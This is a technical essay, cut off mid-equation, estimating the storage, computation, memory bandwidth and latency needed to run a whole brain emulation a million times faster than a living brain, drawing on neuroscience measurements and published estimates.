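# The computing needed to run a whole brain emulation a million times faster than a living brain

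## Storing a brain, running it, and running it faster

A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the behaviour of a particular brain by computing what that brain's neurons and synapses do. The idea is also called "uploading". In a short piece for Edge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it as the route to artificial intelligence that imitates biology most closely, since it starts from a very detailed three-dimensional map of an actual brain.

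No human brain has been emulated, but people who write about the future of intelligence have long suggested that an emulation might think a million times faster than the person it came from. A machine running at that speed would need enough storage to hold a description of the brain. It would also need enough processing power to run the emulation that fast, and this requirement scales differently from storage.

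### What the program has to compute

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and sends out signals along a thin fibre called the axon. The signal it sends is a nerve impulse, or spike, a change in voltage across the cell's membrane that lasts about a millisecond at any one point. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* compares the spike's movement to falling dominoes. Ions flow through open channels in the membrane and change the voltage there, which opens the neighbouring channels.

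At the far end the impulse reaches a synapse, the junction with another neuron, where it usually releases a chemical that pushes the second neuron's voltage up or down. If enough upward pushes arrive close together, the second neuron fires too. Synapses differ in strength, and use changes that strength for periods ranging from seconds to years. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity and regard them as the basis of learning and memory.

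An emulation has to reproduce this machinery as well as the behaviour it produces. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary may copy the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

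The same authors count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the original brain's neurons. That threshold is a convention, and meeting it does not make a model accurate.

People debating how much computing a mind needs also compare emulation with two other kinds of program. A transcoded mind would be a particular person's mind rewritten as a smaller program that kept the person's behaviour without simulating each neuron. Native AIs, such as today's language models, are software that engineers designed and trained without copying a brain.

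### A stored brain does nothing

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes a digital neuron as a formula that turns inputs into a firing pattern. Adjustable parameters set properties such as how quickly the neuron recovers after a spike. Researchers get the wiring by slicing, imaging and tracing dead tissue, but they need recordings of living neurons' activity to set many of the other parameters.

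The stored description specifies a particular brain by recording its neurons, their connections, the connection strengths and the remaining parameters. These data do nothing on their own, so to produce behaviour a computer must also hold a running state. This is the set of values that change from moment to moment, such as each neuron's present voltage and the short-lived traces that plasticity depends on. An emulation's thinking would consist of the computer repeatedly reading the description and the state, calculating the state a fraction of a millisecond later, and storing the new values.

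A synapse stores its strength and applies it in the same place, so a living brain has no separate loop of this sort. An ordinary computer keeps the strength in memory and moves it to a processor every time a calculation uses it, and this traffic matters a great deal.

So a machine for running brains faces four demands:

- **Capacity** is how many bytes it can hold.
- **Arithmetic** is how many calculations it can do, in FLOP/s: floating-point operations, or basic steps on decimal numbers, per second.
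- **Memory bandwidth** is how many bytes it can read from or write to memory per second. A machine built from many processors needs bandwidth on the links between them as well.
- **Latency** is the delay before a signal or a requested piece of data arrives.

A computer can have plenty of processing power but too little memory, or the reverse. For simulations at the scale of a mammal's brain, Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of processing power. Schons describes "memory walls", where processors spend most of their time moving data. Both assessments concern machines that aren't meant to simulate a brain faster than real time.

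### Ten neurons at a million times life

A toy network illustrates how speed affects each computing demand. It has ten neurons, each with a synapse onto each of the other nine, which makes 90 synapses. Each synapse has one number for its strength, and each neuron has five fixed parameters. At four bytes a number, this stored description takes 560 bytes. The running state is ten voltages, which take another 40 bytes, so the whole network fits in 600 bytes.

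If the network runs in steps of one millisecond, and each step requires two operations per synapse and a dozen per neuron, then one step takes 300 operations and one simulated second takes 300,000. If the processor also reads all 600 bytes and writes back the ten new voltages, it moves 640 bytes per step.

The speedup factor is the number of seconds the emulated mind experiences per second of outside time. The machine has a millisecond to compute each step at a factor of one, and a nanosecond (a billionth of a second) at a factor of a million.

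| Demand | At the speed of life | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 600 bytes | 600 bytes, plus some working space |
| Arithmetic | 300,000 FLOP/s | 300 billion FLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 640,000 bytes per second | 640 billion bytes per second |
| Time allowed per step | 1 millisecond | 1 nanosecond |

Running the emulation faster barely increases the storage it needs, because the network is the same. Copies and messages in transit between processors take some extra space. Learning adds little, since each new synaptic strength overwrites the old one. The required operations per second and bandwidth rise by exactly the speedup factor, and every permitted delay shrinks by the same factor.

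The compute-to-storage ratio is the number of FLOP/s per byte held in memory. For the toy network, it is 500 at the speed of a living brain and 500 million at a million times that speed. You can therefore tell very little about the machine that could run a brain fast from the size of its stored description alone.

More efficient software reduces the computing needed before any speedup. The scheme above is a clock-driven simulation, which updates every synapse at every step, whether or not anything happened there. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when an impulse reaches it. If each of the ten neurons fires five times a second, the event-driven version makes 450 synapse updates a second instead of 90,000, or 200 times fewer. Running it a million times faster still multiplies that figure by a million, to 450 million updates a second.

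The toy network's latency requirement is harder to meet than the table's other two. A single modern graphics processor can do far more than 300 billion operations a second and has enough bandwidth, but each step must finish within a nanosecond. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a short post by Ege Erdil from January 2024, points out that on Nvidia's A100 processor even a read from the L1 cache, the small store closest to the arithmetic units, takes about 30 clock ticks, or roughly 30 nanoseconds. That is the time allowed for 30 steps, so even ten neurons stored in 600 bytes can't reach a million-fold speedup if each step has to wait for a read from that cache.

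Adding processors does not fix this. The steps have to run in order, because whether a neuron fires now depends on which neurons fired a moment ago. Processors can share the work within a step. With ten processors, one per neuron, each does 30 operations per step, but it must receive any impulses from the other nine before the next step begins. Past some number of processors, sending the messages adds more time than dividing the arithmetic saves. Engineers call the speedup from adding processors to a simulation of fixed size strong scaling, and it always has a limit.

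A million copies of the network, each running at the speed of life, would together need 300 billion FLOP/s, the same as one copy running a million times faster. They would need much more memory, because each copy has its own state, but each would still have a millisecond to compute each step, which is ample. A data centre that could run a million emulated people at normal speed could therefore not necessarily run one of them a million times faster.

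Human reaction times impose the same constraint on a larger scale. In an example from The Conversation, a sprinter hears the gun, decides to run and starts moving in under 150 milliseconds, with signals passing from the inner ear through many structures of the nervous system to the legs. An emulation running a million times faster would have to do all of this within 150 nanoseconds, which is enough time for about five of those cache reads in sequence. Circuits in which each synapse is a physical component could avoid the reads altogether, but they would be a different kind of machine from a computer running a program.

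### Where the million came from

A year contains about 31.6 million seconds, so an emulated mind running a million times faster than a living brain lives through a year in 31.6 seconds and a millennium in a little under nine hours. At a thousand times the speed of a living brain, a year takes about nine hours, and at ten thousand times, it takes 53 minutes.

The million-fold figure goes back at least to 1986, when K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* compared the switching and signal speeds of electronics with those of the brain and estimated that brainlike electronic devices could run roughly a million times faster. Yudkowsky (2006) used the same figure in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a draft chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), but applied it to AI in general rather than to brain emulation. He imagined an AI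 waiting a week for a laboratory to make some proteins, and calculated that the week would amount to 19,500 years of thinking time. (The exact figure is closer to 19,200; he seems to have rounded the subjective year down to 31 seconds.) A speedup factor measures only how fast a mind runs, and the chapter also quotes the writer Vernor Vinge, who doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever arrive at a human insight.

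A 2011 online essay concluded that an artificial cortex could think millions of times faster than a living one if each synapse were replaced by a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. The essay based this on the fact that electronic parts switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire at most a few hundred times. It assumed a complete understanding of the brain's circuits and acknowledged that moving data between regions would be difficult. One reader objected that the essay skipped most of the hard problems in getting from a fast artificial neuron to a working cortex, and from there to a particular person's mind, and that objection still seems right.

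The best-known version is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which uses the term speed superintelligence for a mind like a human one but much faster. Its simplest example is a whole brain emulation on "fast hardware". Bostrom wrote that at ten thousand times the speed of a living brain, the emulation could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is right, since four or five hours at ten thousand times speed is about five years, and a millennium at a million times speed fits into a longish working day if the emulation never rests. But the passage is meant to convey what such speeds would be like, and it specifies the hardware only as "fast".

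The figure of a million comes from comparing the parts of computers and brains. Transistors are much quicker than neurons, and signals travel perhaps two million times faster in a computer's wiring than in a nerve. Turning either ratio into a speed of thought requires assuming how many electronic steps replace one biological step, and the answer depends almost entirely on that assumption. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, assumes a thousand transistor switchings in a row for each neural impulse. Transistors switch a billion times a second and fast neurons fire a hundred times a second, a ratio of ten million, so this assumption leaves a speedup of ten thousand. A speedup of a million would allow no more than ten switchings in a row per impulse. The supplement adds that none of this predicts what a full simulation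 of a neuron would take, and that the count leaves out the work of determining whether a neuron fires at all.

Erdil objects to the processor side of the comparison, since a clock tick is not the time a processor takes to do anything useful. One could fairly reply that a single spike is not a useful thought either, but a real comparison would still have to count how many sequential steps a thought takes in a brain and how many in a machine. The ratio of clock ticks to spikes includes neither count. The million-fold figure is best read as a target somebody might set for a design, rather than the output of one.

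### Brain and body

A living brain constantly receives signals from the rest of the body, and the term "whole brain" doesn't specify how much of that input an emulation includes. A "whole-body" emulation also includes the spinal cord, the senses, the hormones and a simulated body. Zanichelli and colleagues place "whole body" above "whole brain" on their scale of completeness, and report that experts disagree about whether an emulation needs the entire body, only the brain, or only a region of it such as the cortex. Schons argues that any viable emulation must include at least the wiring, accurate neural activity, plasticity, and hormones and similar modulating systems. No existing model has all of these.

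Running a brain faster makes it harder to leave the body out of the emulation. Bostrom describes a mind running at ten thousand times normal speed that watches a friend drop a teacup. He says the cup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet, but a fall from one metre would seem to take about 75 minutes. At a million times normal speed, it would seem to take five days, and a robot body in the ordinary world would seem almost motionless. If the emulated person is to walk, speak and see in anything like the usual way, the body and its surroundings must also be software, which takes additional computing, and must run as fast as the brain. A hormone that acts over an hour has to act in 3.6 milliseconds, and a scene that refreshes 60 times a second for a living eye has to refresh 60 million times a second.

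## Tissue measurements: how much information must be stored

A brain has at least a thousand synapses per neuron, so the size of the stored description depends almost entirely on the number of synapses and how many bits each one needs. Estimates of both come from small pieces of dead tissue.

### Counting neurons and synapses

Researchers usually estimate the number of neurons in a brain with a method called the isotropic fractionator. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, a survey of eight carnivoran species, describes the steps. Researchers dissolve the tissue in detergent, which leaves the cell nuclei floating free, then shake the liquid until it is uniform and count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope. A stain for a protein called NeuN shows what fraction of the nuclei came from neurons. A few kinds of neuron lack the protein, so the method misses them.

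The familiar figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study in which Azevedo and colleagues applied the method to the brains of four men who had died aged 50 to 71, and got an average of 86.1 billion. Goriely calculated in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) that a sample of four only places the true average between 73 and 99 billion, with 95% confidence. The one other whole-brain study he could find covered five women aged 71 to 84 and gave a range of 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group did that second study, has nevertheless defended a figure of about 86 billion in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The dispute hardly affects storage directly, because identifying one neuron takes 36 bits if there are 61 billion and 37 bits if there are 99 billion.

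Synapse counts are much less certain. Published totals for the whole brain mostly run from 100 to 170 trillion, all extrapolated from counts in tiny tissue samples. One way to get a total is to multiply the number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, collected averages from 1,000 to about 30,000, the highest from a sample with only 158 neurons. He considers 1,000 to 10,000 more credible, which for 86 billion neurons gives 43 to 430 trillion synapses. These totals are halved because each synapse joins two neurons. Halving is correct if the averages include both a neuron's inputs and its outputs, but if they include only inputs, the totals are too low by a factor of two.

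The multiplication also uses the same figure for every neuron. Because about 80% of neurons are in the cerebellum, Nowinski's method gives it more than five times as much synaptic data as the cerebral cortex. That is hard to believe, since most of the cerebellum's neurons are tiny granule cells that receive only a few inputs each.

The other way to estimate the number of synapses is to multiply their density by the volume of tissue. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre everywhere in the cortex. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, which compares several mammals, uses 500 million. A cubic millimetre of human temporal lobe contained 150 million. It was the largest piece of human brain that anyone had imaged at this resolution when Nowinski wrote. For a cortex of roughly 500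 cubic centimetres, these densities give 330, 250 and 75 trillion synapses, excluding the rest of the brain. So 170 trillion is a reasonable working figure, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction.

### From the size of a spine to a number of bits

The number of bits needed to store a synapse's strength depends on how precisely the brain sets it. If strengths varied randomly by half their value, recording them to three decimal places would mostly preserve noise. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) uses a natural experiment to measure this precision.

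Most excitatory synapses in the hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories, sit on spines. Spines are small knobs on dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. A spine with a bigger head generally has a stronger synapse. Occasionally one axon makes two synapses onto the same dendrite. Both synapses then receive the same incoming spikes and are exposed to the same activity in the receiving cell, so any difference in size between them shows how imprecisely that activity sets synapse size.

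The team used electron microscope images of a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres. The block contained 449 synapses, and 287 of them sat on spines that were complete enough to measure. Ten pairs of spines shared both an axon and a dendrite, and images from two more rats supplied another seven pairs. The spine heads in each pair had nearly the same volume. Spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites matched no better than spines picked at random.

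For each pair the team calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the two volumes divided by their mean. The median was 0.083, and small spines matched as closely as large ones. The largest heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. The team then worked out how many distinct sizes would fit into that range if an ideal observer had to tell each size from its neighbour 69% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.083, each size must be about 17% larger than the one before it, so the number of sizes is

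log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26

and it takes log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, to record which of the 26 a synapse has. A stricter threshold of 76% lowers this only slightly, to 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

The precision is surprising because a single spike often releases no transmitter. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse with a 10% chance of release would need to average over about 1,300 spikes to reach that precision, which would take around 22 minutes at one spike a second.

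Nine years later, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues reanalysed the same block of tissue in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024). They sorted 288 spine heads by volume and put the smallest into a bin with every other head that differed from it in size by no more than the two members of a typical pair do. The smallest remaining head started the next bin, and repeating this produced 24 bins. They calculated the Shannon entropy, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which bin a spine belongs to. It was 4.1 bits, with a standard error of about 0.4. If the bins had been equally full, it would have been log₂ 24, or 4.59 bits.

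They object that the older method fills the whole range with sizes, including stretches where no spine has been found. Adding one unusually large spine from an earlier study raised the older method's count from 26 to 39, but the new method's only from 24 to 25. They also used a coefficient of variation of 0.12 for the pairs rather than 0.083. Most of that increase seems to come from dividing by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the standard deviation, which makes the result for two values √2 times larger. Putting 0.12 into the 2015 formula gives about 19 sizes, or 4.2 bits, very close to the new result.

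The comparison across mammals used another method and found 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine, with 2.7 to 2.8 for the volumes of spines in rat hippocampus. None of these studies measured strength directly, and the two rat hippocampus analyses left out synapses directly on a dendrite's shaft. Still, five bits looks like enough for the strength of an ordinary excitatory synapse, which is fewer than the 32 bits used for each strength in the toy network of ten neurons.

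### Two petabytes, mostly addresses

A common allowance is 100 bits per synapse. For 170 trillion synapses that comes to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 2.1 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Here is one way to divide up the hundred bits:

| Item | Bits per synapse | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 86 billion neurons is the target | 37 | 0.79 petabytes |
| Which of up to 30,000 contacts on that neuron | 15 | 0.32 petabytes |
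| Strength | 5 | 0.11 petabytes |
| Synapse type, delay and anything else | 43 | 0.91 petabytes |

Identifying a synapse's target neuron takes more than seven times as much space as recording the synapse's strength. The file can list synapses under the neuron that sends the signal, so it has to identify that neuron only once. Even at 1,000 bits per neuron, the neurons' own parameters would take about 11 terabytes, or half a percent of the total.

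Nowinski estimates a similar size using a different method. His most compact record of a synapse takes 9 bytes, or 72 bits, and contains only the wiring. Adding a position and a radius increases it to 25 bytes, or 4.3 petabytes for 170 trillion synapses. He stores the radius as a 4-byte number, which is far more precise than the spine measurements justify.

The addresses can be shortened by sorting each neuron's 2,000 or so targets into numerical order and storing only the gaps between them. For random wiring, this takes about 27 bits per synapse instead of 37. *A Differentiable Brain Simulator Bridging Brain Simulation and Brain-Inspired Computing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a record of which neurons in the brain connect would take nearly 100 terabytes. With 170 trillion synapses, that is less than five bits each, which would be enough only if the wiring were very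 far from random. The paper's own software regenerates connections from a fixed rule whenever a neuron fires instead of storing them. This suits a generic network but not a copy of a particular brain.

Real wiring certainly isn't random, because a spine can only reach axons that pass close by. Stepanyants, in *Has the Brain Maximized its Information Storage Capacity?*, calculated how much choice this leaves. He defined the filling fraction, f, as the number of actual synapses divided by the number of places where an axon passes within a spine's length of a dendrite. It lies between about 0.1 and 0.3 in the tissues he considered. His formula for the information in the choice of partners is

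1.25 − log₂ f bits per synapse

which gives 3 to 4.6 bits. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* combines wiring choices and strengths to get 5 to 10 bits per synapse. That would be 100 to 200 terabytes for the whole brain.

So why allow 100 bits? Saying "the third axon within reach" is useful only to someone who already knows where all the axons go. A file using such short addresses must also store the path of every axon and dendrite, and Nowinski cites an earlier estimate of 20 to 80 petabytes for models of those shapes. A coarser map might do, but no one has shown how coarse it could be. The smaller figures are better read as estimates of what the brain can write into its synapses once the cells are in place. (Thomas Landauer's estimate of what people actually remember is far smaller still.)

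### The images are much larger than the brain they describe

A scan produces far more data than the description needs. A human brain occupies about 1,200 cubic centimetres, and one cubic centimetre contains 10¹⁸ cubes 10 nanometres on a side. At one byte per cube, the images take about 10²¹ bytes, or a million petabytes. Nowinski gives 2.8 million petabytes for the same resolution and a thousand times more for 1 nanometre. He thinks the finer resolution is necessary to see electrical synapses, where the gap between cells is only a few nanometres wide.

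The images of the cubic millimetre of human temporal lobe, 5,292 slices with pixels 4 nanometres across, came to 2.1 petabytes. The annotated list of its cells, synapses and layers came to nearly 27 gigabytes, smaller by a factor of almost 80,000. That is still about 180 bytes per synapse, and at the same rate a whole brain would take 31 petabytes. The estimate of 2 petabytes for a whole brain's description therefore assumes the data is packed more compactly than in this database, which was built for researchers to search.

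In principle, a scanning project could process the images slab by slab and delete them as it went, but it would need great confidence in its software. The scan destroys the brain, so if a synaptic feature that the software hadn't recorded turned out years later to matter, it could be recovered only from the images.

### What an electron microscope leaves out

That risk is real, because an electron microscope shows shapes and very little chemistry. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it mostly misses which transmitter a synapse uses, which receptors it has, how ion channels are distributed, and the proteins that mark different classes of cell. Two synapses that look the same may therefore behave differently. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses, can also preserve molecular labels. But most existing wiring maps have few such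 labels, and nobody yet knows which of them an emulation would need.

Nowinski notes that the receiving side of a synapse contains more than 1,000 kinds of protein, and that the presence or absence of ten of them could define 1,023 types of synapse. The table shows roughly how much extra details would add to the 2.1 petabytes. The precision in each row is an assumption chosen only to show the scale.

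| Extra detail | Assumed cost | Added storage |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1,023 types for each synapse | 10 bits per synapse | 0.2 petabytes |
| Levels of 1,000 proteins at each synapse | 4 bits per protein | 85 petabytes |
| Ion channels, one setting per neuron | 100 kinds, 1 byte each | 0.009 petabytes |
| Ion channels, varying along the neuron | The same for 1,000 segments | 8.6 petabytes |
| Gene expression in each neuron | 20,000 genes, 2 bytes each | 3.4 petabytes |

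Much of this detail may be redundant. If all neurons of one type have nearly the same channels and active genes, the file needs only a type label for each neuron, perhaps 12 bits, and one shared description of each type. But if experience makes neurons of the same type differ in ways that affect behaviour, the file has to record those differences for each cell. Images of dead tissue can't show which is true, so finding out would take recordings and experiments on living cells.

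Even the largest estimate in the table is less than one ten-thousandth the size of the raw images. If the 2-petabyte estimate omits chemistry that an emulation needs, the description could be about 40 times larger and still be small enough to store. Some experts think an emulation might have to track individual protein molecules and their changing shapes, in which case the estimate would be far too low.

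### Where to keep it

DNA is the densest storage medium anyone has made to work. One gram contains about 1.8 × 10²¹ nucleotides, the units that make up the strand. Each is one of four kinds and can therefore store two bits, so a gram can hold about 450,000 petabytes. At that density, the description of a brain would weigh about 5 millionths of a gram. Practical schemes need many copies of each strand and extra data for correcting errors, but even if they wasted 99.9% of the capacity, the description would weigh only about 5 milligrams.

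Reading DNA takes hours because it requires a chemical process. The next table compares this delay with those of other media, using round figures for ordinary equipment. The last column multiplies each delay by a million to show how long it would seem to a mind running that much faster.

| Medium | Amount needed for 2.1 petabytes | Delay before data arrives | Delay as experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
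| DNA | About 5 milligrams | Hours | Centuries |
| Magnetic tape | About 120 cartridges | A minute | Nearly 2 years |
| Hard disk | About 70 drives | 10 milliseconds | Nearly 3 hours |
| Flash | About 20 large drives | 100 microseconds | 100 seconds |
| Main memory | About 16,000 modules | 100 nanoseconds | A tenth of a second |
| Cache closest to the arithmetic units | About 100 million graphics processors | 30 nanoseconds | 30 milliseconds |

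Each step has a nanosecond to run, so if the program must wait for each piece of data, main memory is a hundred times too slow and flash is a hundred thousand times too slow.

A program that reads synapses in a fixed order can avoid some of the waiting by requesting data early. Its speed then depends on the transfer rate, which is also poor in dense media. Reading a full 30-terabyte hard disk once takes more than a day, but even an event-driven emulation must read each synapse's strength several times per simulated second. Spreading the same data over more disks would help, but most of each disk would be empty, so the storage would no longer be dense.

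This distinction matters when comparing a brain with existing supercomputers. Nowinski lists 37 petabytes of memory for the American supercomputer Frontier, but that figure includes its flash drives. He lists 10.9 petabytes of system memory for Aurora, another American supercomputer. That is enough to hold the 2.1-petabyte description five times, but the emulation would also need memory for values that change while it runs. DNA or tape could preserve the description for decades, but a computer would have to copy all of it into faster memory before the emulation could start.

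## Calculations: how much computing each stored byte needs

Nobody knows how many operations per second it takes to run a brain from its stored description. Published estimates for running a human brain at normal speed range from 10¹³ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, and most of the disagreement is about how much biological detail the program has to imitate.

### More detail, more arithmetic

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the computing needed at several levels of detail. For each level, they counted the things the program has to track, such as neurons, synapses or molecules, and multiplied by the rough amount of computing needed to simulate one. The research group AI Impacts (2015) lists the results for the three levels that participants in the roadmap's workshop found most plausible. The last column shows each result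 divided by 170 trillion synapses.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s at normal speed | Operations per synapse per second |
|---|---|---|
| Network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 6,000 |
| Electrophysiology: the electrical state of each cell's membrane | 10²² | 60 million |
| Metabolome: also the concentrations of chemicals | 10²⁵ | 60 billion |

The rows differ so much because finer detail means more pieces to update and shorter time steps. For example, if a program divides each neuron into 1,000 pieces and must then use time steps a tenth as long to keep the results accurate, it does 10,000 times as much arithmetic. This accounts for the whole difference between the first two rows.

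Zanichelli and colleagues quote the roadmap's range across a wider set of levels as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, with storage from 5 × 10¹⁵ to about 10²⁸ bits. The lowest storage figure is about 0.6 petabytes, less than a third of the 2.1-petabyte description, and the highest is over a trillion petabytes.

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) handles this uncertainty by drawing the level of detail at random from a distribution centred on detailed electrophysiology. It also uses random guesses about budgets, scanning, neuroscience and the future price of computing. Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56% of its 100,000 scenarios. Sandberg left out storage because he thought it would very likely be sufficient many years before processing was. The computing requirement in the model is for one emulation at normal speed.

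### Carlsmith's four methods

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how much computing would be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain does. Matching the brain's performance is easier than emulating a brain, because a program could do everything a person can do without having that person's memories.

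His "mechanistic" method estimates the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance, and gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. For example, if each of 170 trillion synapses receives one spike a second, and the program needs between 1 and 100 operations to process each spike, the total is between 1.7 × 10¹⁴ and 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is within that range.

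The "functional" method takes the computing that artificial systems use to approximate the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because the artificial system may not do everything the tissue does, and the retina may not be typical of the brain. Some estimates from neural-network models of retinal neurons are higher than his mechanistic range, but he considers them weak evidence.

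A third method, the "limit" method, estimates an upper bound on the brain's computing. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain uses roughly 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If the equivalent of one floating-point operation erases at least a few bits, the brain does the equivalent of no more than about 10²¹ such operations a second. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, though several of the experts were confident in arguments like it. The fourth method, which he discusses only briefly, uses the amount of communication inside the brain as evidence of its computing capacity.

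Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. He estimated a chance of under 10% that the task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He warned that the experts he consulted may have been unusually sympathetic to low figures, and noted that it's easier to show that an amount is enough than that it's necessary.

For 170 trillion synapses, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s allows about six operations per synapse per second. That might be enough for a program that uses the brain's wiring efficiently, but it looks like very little for one that must also reproduce how each synapse weakens with use, recovers and changes during learning. 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is therefore better treated as an optimistic estimate for emulation than as a central one.

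Carlsmith's figures assume a computer with enough memory and bandwidth to keep its processors busy, though he says memory and bandwidth are often the real bottleneck. He cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic strengths in a brain simulation, so he had the program regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. This takes less storage and more computation, but it can't reproduce a particular person's wiring.

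### Counting operations for each neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues count the operations in the equations that neuroscientists use for neurons and synapses, then multiply by the number of each. The next table shows how much the count depends on the neuron model. The last column scales the operation counts to 86 billion neurons.

| Neuron model | What it tracks | Operations per millisecond | All neurons, FLOP/s |
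|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | One voltage, which drains away until enough input triggers a spike | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Izhikevich | A voltage and a recovery variable | 10 to 40 in coarse versions | 9 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | A voltage and the state of several kinds of ion channel | A few hundred to over 1,000 | About 3 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, five compartments | The same in five connected pieces of the cell | 3,450 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

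The models that need less computing leave out behaviour that may matter. An integrate-and-fire neuron has no branches, so it can't reproduce the local spikes that occur in real dendrites. Five compartments are probably enough to capture some of these effects, but Zanichelli and colleagues say that highly detailed models could need hundreds. At the other extreme, simulating every atom in a neuron's ion channels takes so much computing that typical runs cover less than a few microseconds of biological time. Researchers can use those runs to set the parameters of simpler models, but they can't simulate a whole brain this way.

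The report works through two scenarios. The simpler one uses integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose current rises and fades after each spike. The more complex one combines five-compartment neurons with Tsodyks–Markram synapses, in which each spike uses up some of a limited supply of transmitter and the supply then recovers. The report calls this scenario "moderately complex" but still far from full biological realism. Both scenarios omit long-term plasticity, so neither emulation could form a new memory.

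### Updating every synapse 10,000 times a second

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by a user called djbinder, estimates the hardware needed for the more complex scenario. The full calculation is in one of the appendices, which are labelled as rough estimates. The author says that the ideas are the author's own, but that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote most of the appendices and that they are "less polished". The calculation's arithmetic is easy to check and mostly correct.

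The calculation starts with a clock-driven simulation that takes steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 a second. Each step takes about eight operations per synapse and about 345 per neuron.

| Component | Number | FLOP/s each | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 3.45 million | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Synapses | 170 trillion | 80,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

Simulating one neuron takes 43 times as much arithmetic as simulating one synapse. But there are about 2,000 synapses for every neuron, so synapses account for 98% of the arithmetic.

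They also account for most of the memory traffic. The post allows 16 bytes for each synapse, which comes to 2.7 petabytes. The program has to read all of them 10,000 times a second:

170 trillion × 16 bytes × 10,000 ≈ 27 exabytes per second

(An exabyte is a thousand petabytes.) This covers reading only, and writing the new values back adds more.

The post measures these needs in Nvidia H100s, graphics processors widely used for AI. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read about 3 terabytes a second from it. Most of its advertised speed comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply large, dense blocks of numbers. The post assumes that brain simulation can't use them, because each neuron connects to only a tiny, irregular selection of other neurons. The H100's other circuits do about 67 trillion operations a second on 4-byte numbers or 130 trillion on 2-byte numbers.

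With 4-byte numbers, the clock-driven emulation needs 34,000 H100s to hold its data, 209,000 to do the arithmetic and 9 million to supply the raw bandwidth. The post then assumes that better use of each processor's cache could cut the bandwidth requirement tenfold, to about 900,000. That isn't obviously possible, since each H100 would still hold 3 gigabytes of synapses, far more than fits in its cache. One way would be to advance each synapse ten steps each time it is read, which would work if spikes always took at least a millisecond to travel between neurons.

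Zanichelli and colleagues compare the human-brain requirement with Colossus, a cluster that xAI had built from 100,000 H100s. They put its speed at over 100 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, seven times what the clock-driven emulation needs. But without the tensor cores, the cluster reaches only about 13 × 10¹⁸ with 2-byte numbers, slightly less than the emulation needs. It also has only about a ninetieth of the raw bandwidth required.

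### Why skipping idle synapses saves so much

Neurons in the cortex fire perhaps one to five times a second on average. A synapse that receives one spike a second gets no new input in 9,999 of its 10,000 steps. In those steps it only recovers from the last spike, following a known curve.

An event-driven simulation makes use of that curve. If x₀ is the fraction of transmitter left after a spike, and τ is the time constant of recovery, then the fraction available after a further time t is

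x = 1 − (1 − x₀)e^(−t/τ)

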